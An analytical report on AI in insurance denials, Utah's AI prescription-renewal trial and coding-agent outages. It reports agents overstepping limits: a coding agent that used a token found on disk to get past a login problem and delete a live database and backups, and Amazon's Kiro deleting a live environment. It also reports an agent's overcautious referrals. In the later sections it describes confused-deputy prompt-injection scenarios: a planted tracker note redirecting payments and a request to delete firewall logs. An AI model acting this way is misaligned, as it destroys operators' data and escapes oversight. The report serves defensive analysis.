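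In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but he allowed the contract claims to continue. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise, not on how accurate the estimates were.

In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. The company does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the software. The lawsuit may therefore reveal how staff used the estimates, but outsiders may still be unable to test them.

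No court has yet decided whether the algorithm made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, the step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on class certification, and a later entry by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) moved their expert deadline to 14 October.

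### Savings as the objective

An insurer saves as much by refusing a stay that a patient needs as by refusing an unnecessary one. Savings are therefore a poor measure of whether a screening tool works, but they can easily become the main one. The Senate staff describe a model that CVS, another large insurer, tested for inpatient admissions. Its developers had built it to "Maximize Approvals", and CVS concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be denied.

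CVS also introduced an AI programme in April 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. The company first expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. Neither figure measures how many of the shortened or refused stays were unnecessary.

Traditional Medicare has adopted a similar incentive. In June 2025, the federal agency that runs Medicare announced a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), planned to start in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. The agency pays them a share of the spending they prevent and has promised that licensed clinicians will make any decision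 to refuse coverage.

If a company's share were 10%, for example, it would earn $500 for preventing a $5,000 operation and nothing for approving it. Penalties for wrongful refusals could offset this, but only if somebody found the wrongful refusals. Unless the patient appeals, the accounts show the same saving whether the refused operation was necessary or wasteful.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

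Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 10,000 of them, and the insurer overturns 8,000. The 80% overturn rate can't be applied to all the denials, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all 90,000 unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *v* of the appeals, the wrong share *w* must lie in the range

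*av* ≤ *w* ≤ *av* + (1 − *a*)

provided that the appeals reach the right answer. The range is wide whenever few people appeal.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the US health department's inspector general, found that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for care in skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. For all types of care in 2023, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The Lokken complaint alleges that patients appealed about 0.2% of the denials linked to nH Predict and won roughly 90% of those appeals. The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from this allegation.

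| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible wrong share | Highest possible wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| All Medicare Advantage care, 2023 | 12% | 80% | about 10% | about 98% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | about 17% | about 99% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | about 0.2% | almost 100% |

The lawsuit's figures are therefore compatible with almost any error rate. Doctors may appeal mainly the cases they expect to win, in which case the denials that were not appealed would be wrong less often than those that were. But very ill patients with nobody to help them may be unable to appeal, and their denials could be wrong more often.

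A reversal can also follow a reasonable denial, as when the doctor left out a document and sent it for the appeal. The patient still had to wait for care that Medicare covers. Insurers hear the first appeal themselves, so they can lower their reversal rate by rejecting more appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation, the reversal rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* (2026).

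A better method is to draw a random sample of denials, appealed or not, and have independent reviewers examine the records. The inspector general did something close to this for denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or an estimated 84,812 requests over the whole year. That sample covered many kinds of care. For skilled nursing in 2024, the lowest possible rate in the table is higher, at 17%, if every reversal corrected a wrong denial.

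In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find denials that patients would probably appeal and win. The stated aim was to make the right decision earlier. But a model trained on past appeals learns which patients appeal as well as which denials are mistaken. An insurer using such a model could correct the errors affecting patients likely to appeal and leave the others in place. Its reversal rate would fall, making the improvement look much larger than it was.

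### How carefully people check

Having a doctor approve each denial protects patients only if the doctor has the time and freedom to disagree with the software. Insurers told the Senate subcommittee that people made the final decision on every denial, but its investigators found ways in which employees may have felt pressure to follow the software's recommendations.

According to internal documents reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth set its coordinators a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer but would then need another to leave early. Even if the medical directors were entirely independent, the target could still shape which cases they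 saw.

Software can also influence a careful reviewer through what it highlights. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that pointed clinicians to evidence in a patient's file and cut six to ten minutes from each review. In tests of a separate model that sorted requests, reviews were faster and there were more denials. According to the minutes of a company meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be correct, and finding such evidence is useful, but if a tool finds reasons to refuse care more reliably than reasons to approve it, an honest reviewer who relies on it will refuse too often.

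A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges much less checking. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the suit claims that Cigna's PxDx system let doctors deny requests for payment in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for anyone to read a medical record. Cigna has said publicly that PxDx matches billing codes and does not use AI. It has also said that PxDx does not deny patients care because it applies to treatment they have already received, but a denial could still leave a patient with the bill.

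Even attentive clinicians may not notice that a tool performs badly, because they see one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning tool, before anyone evaluated it independently. A later test on 38,455 hospital stays, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who receives a false alert learns that it was wrong about that patient, but not how often the model is wrong or how many cases it misses.

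None of this evidence measures how often insurance reviewers would catch a mistaken estimate. An insurer could measure this by mixing old cases with known answers into the normal queue, attaching deliberately wrong predictions to some of them, and counting how many of those predictions the reviewers correct. If they corrected few, requiring their approval would add little protection.

In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare whether it still prohibits AI from making final denials and what it does to stop software from unduly influencing clinicians.

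### If an agent carried out the decision

An agent could take over most of a coordinator's work, including reading the facility's notes, comparing the patient's progress with the projected stay, requesting missing records and sending the notice that ends coverage. The underlying prediction might be no worse than before, but a person who now sees that a patient still cannot climb the stairs at home would lose the chance to object before the notice went out.

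An agent with the wrong goal could also find new ways to pursue it. If the insurer told it to keep stays close to the projection, the agent could send another termination notice a few days after each appeal a patient won, at almost no cost to the insurer. The patient would have to appeal every time. Repeated notices are already a concern with human staff, and the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had received one after winning an appeal.

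A fault would spread widely if one company supplied the agent to many insurers. NaviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's study. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. The company was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

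The rule for naviHealth's coordinators would be a reasonable limit on an AI agent, which could then approve care but not deny it or end coverage. A wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive the patient of treatment. In other areas of medicine, approval itself can be dangerous, as with the automatic prescription renewals that Utah is testing.

The agent would still influence denials under the rule. The Senate staff warn that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a recommendation even when software is only allowed to approve requests. Every case that reached a doctor would be one the agent had declined to approve, and the doctor would know it. The insurer could reduce this effect by also sending doctors a random sample of cases the agent would have approved, without marking which were which.

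## Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

Letting software approve requests but never refuse them protects patients less with prescriptions than with insurance, because a wrong approval may keep a patient on a drug that a doctor would have stopped. Utah has been testing automatic approval of prescription renewals since January 2026. Doctronic, a company that also runs a free health chatbot, built the system from several AI agents based on language models. It renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Human review is due to be withdrawn in stages, but in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the results so far come from the system working under a doctor's review.

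### What the state waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, makes an exception for Doctronic. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful practice when the company's software authorises a renewal. It also will not discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

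The waiver applies only to state rules. Federal law also does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic must cover any losses the state suffers, and an injured patient can still sue the company, but it is less clear what the patient would win. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed all liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The State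 of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the trial.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet settled whether a company in Doctronic's position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

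### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Under the contract, she opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

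Next, the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If they fit, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. It cannot change the dose or start a new drug. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

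Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) in January that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system refused to renew a normally eligible prescription for its reporter and transferred the reporter to a video chat.

The original list had 192 drugs, including melatonin, vitamin E, antidepressants, non-insulin diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the office's memorandum, the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not fit that description well, because the memorandum also calls for current laboratory results before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for a blood test with chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.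 It also proposes extra questions about bleeding and regular visits to a doctor, and recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state's slides report that one drug has since come off the list.

The system's main weakness may be that it lacks clinical information. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or discharge notes. A hospital may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still looks active, and the software cannot detect this unless the patient mentions it. Drug Topics (2026) carried a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril but the system cannot.

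The office considered requiring access to each patient's full health record. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must suggest that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and must note the reason if they decline.

### The company's accuracy study

Doctronic often cites a 99.2% agreement with doctors. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study by Pavelle, his co-founder Adam Oskowitz and others. They compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or online consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases.

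In at least 18% of cases, then, the treatment plans counted as matching even though the leading diagnoses did not. This made agreement on treatment a fairly easy test to pass, though such matches can be reasonable, since a cold and mild flu both call for rest.

The study also examined urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, clinicians mostly decide what to do that day about new complaints. A renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription, which a patient may not know or think to mention. The study is some evidence that the AI can hold a sensible medical conversation, but it does not measure how often the AI would renew a drug that it should have stopped.

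### Three stages of review

The contract sets out how human review is to shrink:

- **Stage one** covers the first 250 patients. A doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Stage two** covers the next 1,000 patients. A doctor still reviews every decision, but only after the system has issued the renewal.
- **Stage three** has no fixed end. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

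Press reports describe a stricter first stage. Fortune wrote that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Medical Economics (2026) gave a similar account. The drug list has nine categories, so that would mean 2,250 renewals. The contract and the journal article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) mention only 250 patients in total, which would average about 1.3 per drug across 192 drugs.

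The second stage is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a review of a 10% sample, which would end full review much sooner than the contract does.

The company must first demonstrate consistent safety, not just reach 250 patients, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The contract lists the measures to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system has to reach.

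### What a clean record can prove

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes mistakes will often get through 250 cases without one. Statisticians therefore calculate the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record.

If each renewal has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

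(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error give an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the error rate. A system with that error rate would make about 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

Many of those mistakes would be harmless. A serious harm that occurred once in 10,000 renewals would affect about ten patients in 100,000, and there would be a 97.5% chance (0.9999²⁵⁰) that no case appeared in the first 250 renewals. The table assumes that each patient has one renewal and that reviewers catch every error.

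| Renewals reviewed without an error | 95% upper bound on error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 renewals | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of stage one) | 1.2% | 1,200 | 97.5% |
| 1,250 (end of stage two) | 0.24% | 240 | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5% |

Stages one and two can therefore reveal common faults but probably not rare ones. Industrial engineers, who limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, have the same difficulty detecting rare failures.

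Sampling in stage three would help only a little. If ten renewals in 100,000 are seriously harmful, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them, and a 5% sample has about a 60% chance. Doctors would learn more from the same effort if they read most of the blood thinner renewals and few of the vitamin ones.

The bound also assumes that errors are independent, and in software they often are not. If the system misses a particular drug interaction, it may do so for every patient who takes both drugs, and a trial without such a patient would not reveal the error. The bound applies only to the version that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates, and after a substantial one the count should arguably start again.

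### The first results

The trial's early record was imperfect. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would approve about 655 of these and question 65. The second would side with the AI in about 43 of the 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve. At the same rate, 100,000 recommended renewals would include about 3,000 such cases. These would not necessarily harm patients, since the state's slides describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild, and a doctor who asks for a recent blood test may find no problem.

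The 97% is generous, though, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 approvals if he had read them too.

Both doctors also relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not have known about it either. According to the slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the AI's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the AI missed relevant facts. Checking that would require comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full records. The reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

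Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals for clinical reasons "overly cautious", and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a needless appointment, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would question. The 91% agreement was measured before any such change.

### Manipulating the agent

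Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported concerns at the launch that people with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, reported that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities.

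The office replied that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The finding concerned hostile users, so a lower risk to typical users does not rebut it. The hard stops are a stronger defense, provided that they are enforced outside the model.

The status page does not identify the testers or the product they attacked. An attack that works on Doctronic's public chatbot, which people use anonymously, may achieve little against the renewal system, which checks identity and existing prescriptions.

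A patient could still try to manipulate the system into renewing a drug on the list, such as one her doctor has told her to stop. She might not need any technical skill, since she could deny having side effects. Patients can lie to doctors too, but a doctor may notice a side effect such as bruising. In stage three, people would read at most a tenth of the conversations. Doctronic proposes that another language model check all of them, but text that misleads one model may also mislead a similar one.

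### Access, cost and the doctors' objections

One argument for the trial is that it could help patients who cannot easily see a doctor. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors.

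Missing medication is also dangerous, and researchers have linked it to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But that total includes people who forget their pills, cannot afford them or dislike the side effects, and automatic renewal would not help most of these people. After about three months of the trial, Utah had no robust evidence of benefit, partly because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

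Doctors do not always review ordinary renewals carefully either. The memorandum points out that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It argues that a full-record requirement would hold the AI to a standard that these services do not meet. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because emergency doctors can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know her, and a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

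The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April asking it to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or catch a side effect, and that without that chance a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The American Medical Association has also objected that a renewal is more than a formality, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*.

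The state refused the next day. Its officials said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the trial was safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. The argument about doctors' review will be weaker in stage two, when doctors review each renewal only after the system has issued it, and will no longer apply in stage three, when they review only a sample. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

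### More trials before the first has moved on

Doctronic was still in stage one in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The contract's first 12 months end on 24 October 2026, and the state may extend the contract once, by up to a year.

Utah signed an agreement with another company, Legion Health, in the spring, and on 5 October it announced three more medical trials. In one, August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs for chronic conditions, starting with lower-risk ones. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the August AI agreement has clearer liability terms, better links to health records and independent evaluation, all of which the Doctronic contract originally lacked. Doctors will again review renewals, at first before release and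 in later stages after it, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Another of the new trials goes beyond renewals. Nolla Health's system will assess photographs of a patient's face and can start the patient on certain acne treatments, with a doctor initially checking each prescription. One of the main reasons for treating renewals as low-risk is that the patient has already used the drug, but patients in this trial may not have.

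## Amazon's cloud outage and agents with too much access

Utah requires a doctor to approve each prescription renewal before Doctronic's agents can send it to a pharmacy. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent changed a live system without a second person's approval, and part of the company's cloud service went down. The Financial Times linked the outage to the agent in a February 2026 report, while Amazon blamed an engineer's access settings. The outage did little damage, but an agent that can change a payment system or a hospital's records without approval could do far more.

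### The December interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. In July 2025, Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent based on language models. An engineer describes a job, and Kiro writes the code and can run commands to carry it out.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four unnamed people. They said that AWS engineers let Kiro make "certain changes" in mid-December, which the published accounts do not specify. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, meaning the servers and settings that a program runs on. Engineers often do this with test systems because rebuilding can be quicker than finding a fault. On a live system, customers may have no service until the rebuild is finished.

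The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. It failed in one of the two AWS regions (separate groups of data centres) in mainland China. Amazon says none of its other services failed, its other 38 regions were unaffected, and no customer asked about the interruption. The newspaper's sources say the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration, and it has never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

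Kiro was using the engineer's permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them. The engineer also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

### User error or AI error

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company said a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, had given the engineer broader access than expected. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

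The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reported that the agent had wide permissions. The outage would not have happened that day if Kiro had had narrower permissions or chosen another repair.

They differ more on whether the wide access was a mistake or normal practice. If AWS routinely gave agents all of their operators' permissions, correcting one role's permissions would leave the same danger elsewhere. They also disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

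Neither account explains what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. The engineer may have turned such requests off, in which case no human approved the deletion. Or the engineer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, in which case another approval step would not help much.

Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but in this case the tool reportedly chose the action that took the service down. Coincidence would be a more reasonable explanation in many other outages. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, and if most engineers use such a tool, they will have used it in some of the work before most outages, whatever caused them.

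Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But a script needs somebody to write the delete command, whereas an agent can generate it while trying to fix something else. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require failure rates for comparable changes made with and without AI, which Amazon has not published. Even if the rates were equal, a team that used agents to make twice as many changes would have twice as many failures.

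Older automation can also cause much larger outages. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation software disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services for 15 hours.

### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the new rule is consistent with either cause.

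A similar dispute followed in March 2026, this time about Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

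Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to record each change in an approval tool and have two people review it. Amazon's denial could still be literally true, because these rules applied to all code changes, not only AI-assisted ones. A general rule may also work better than one limited to AI-assisted changes, since an engineer might not mention that an agent had helped.

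The same documents suggest that skipping review did more damage than the AI tool's mistakes. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March in which its Q tool played a part. Three days later, it lost 6.3 million orders because of a change that had not gone through the formal approval process.

The role of AI in the earlier incidents is unclear. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was removed before the meeting.

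### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. More is public about this case than about Amazon's because Crane and Railway, the cloud provider, both published accounts.

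The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a login problem stopped it and it looked for a workaround on its own. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that it found a long-lived token, a string of characters that works like a password, stored on disk. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function, but it gave broad access to the company's Railway account, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups.

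When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Jacobs quotes the reply at length in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates such explanations afterwards and they may not match what led to the action. The agent also mentioned a rule against guessing, which had not stopped it. Railway, unlike the prompt, could have blocked the deletion, but its system accepted the token without asking for confirmation.

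Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted data immediately. That design had suited scripts, which send only the commands their authors wrote. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) has since announced the same 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through the API.

PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had since recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. Customers still had days of disruption, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect cars.

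Kiro had its engineer's access because AWS set it up that way. The PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had given it for the job. Because the token was valid, the agent did not have to break in, unlike agents that have entered systems without permission.

### The confused deputy

An intruder can also exploit an agent's excess access. Guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and allied agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, describes a procurement scenario. A company gives its agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the first agent's decisions. An intruder who takes over one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments.

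The agencies do not name the tool, but it could be a delivery tracker. The agent checks the tracker to see whether some goods have arrived. The intruder makes the tracker report that they have, and adds a note that the supplier has changed banks and needs payment today. The tracker cannot reach the finance system, but the agent can. If the agent treats the note as a genuine instruction, it changes the bank details and approves the payment.

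Security engineers call the agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using its authority to do something the attacker could not do alone. The attacker does not need to steal the agent's password or break into the finance system.

The logs look legitimate because every entry is true. The finance system checks that the request comes from the procurement agent's account and that the account may approve payments. It then records that the agent approved a payment, but doesn't record the tracker's note. Software that is meant to detect unusual behaviour may also miss the fraud, since the agent routinely approves payments.

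To trace the fraud, an auditor would need a record of what the agent had read before it acted. The guidance therefore recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, because if an agent works under an engineer's name, the log may not show which of them issued a command.

A confused deputy can also destroy evidence. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee with no special access asks an agent to install a security patch and adds "please clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to change files across the system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. According to the guidance, agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies present both scenarios as examples and do not report that either has happened.

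### Narrow and short-lived permissions

The procurement agent's owner could start by dividing its work between two agents. One would read emails and delivery reports and prepare payments, but have no access to the bank. The other would make payments, but only to bank details on file and only when the invoice matched an order. The note from the tracker could then mislead the first agent without changing where the money went. A person would call the supplier on a known number before adding new bank details.

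This slows work whenever an agent needs something its designers did not foresee. An agent without permission to restart a server has to stop and ask, perhaps in the middle of the night. Companies may respond by granting broad access, as the one in the scenario did, and then never take it back. The guidance recommends checking authorisation at each request, because a permission that was reasonable at launch may not be a year later.

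Permissions can also expire. Under the guidance, a program would issue the agent a credential for one job and cancel it when the job was done. If a credential works for 15 minutes once a day, a thief who copies it at a random moment has about a 1% chance (15 minutes out of 1,440) of finding it valid. Issuing credentials this way usually adds only a slight delay, but every agent would depend on the program that issues them, and if that program failed, all the agents' work would stop.

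Expiry would have helped PocketOS only if the token had expired before the agent found it. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a short-lived token would have allowed it while the token was valid. Tokens therefore need narrow permissions even if they expire quickly.

### Approval for irreversible actions

Requiring a person to approve every action would remove most of the speed that makes agents useful. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. If only ten of the actions are hard to reverse, reviewing those takes 20 minutes, though the agent may have to wait much longer for a reviewer to become available.

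A rough calculation can help decide which actions need approval. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *c* the cost of the review and delay. Approval is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $50, reviewers catch half of the wrong actions, and deleting the wrong database would cost $100,000. Reviewing every deletion saves money if more than one in 1,000 would be wrong. If the company can restore the database for $1,000, review saves money only if more than one in ten would be wrong. A reliable way to undo actions lets an agent work faster, because fewer of them need review.

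The value of *d* depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer would probably approve a request to "fix the login problem" but probably not one to "delete the volume holding live customer data and all backups". A separate program should write the description the reviewer sees from the command, because an agent that has misunderstood the command may also describe it wrongly. The guidance adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

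### Staged changes and tested rollback

Engineers can limit the harm from a mistake by making changes in stages. A cloud company with 39 regions might apply a change to one, wait an hour, apply it to five more, wait another hour and then do the rest. A fault that appears quickly would reach about 3% of the regions, but the change would take at least two hours longer. That delay matters little for a new feature but is long for an urgent security fix. Staging also does not catch faults that take weeks to appear.

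The guidance applies the same idea to the agent's freedom. The agent starts with limited access and gains more as operators learn how it behaves. Operators should reduce that access if the agent's performance gets worse. Starting with limited access delays the benefits by weeks or months.

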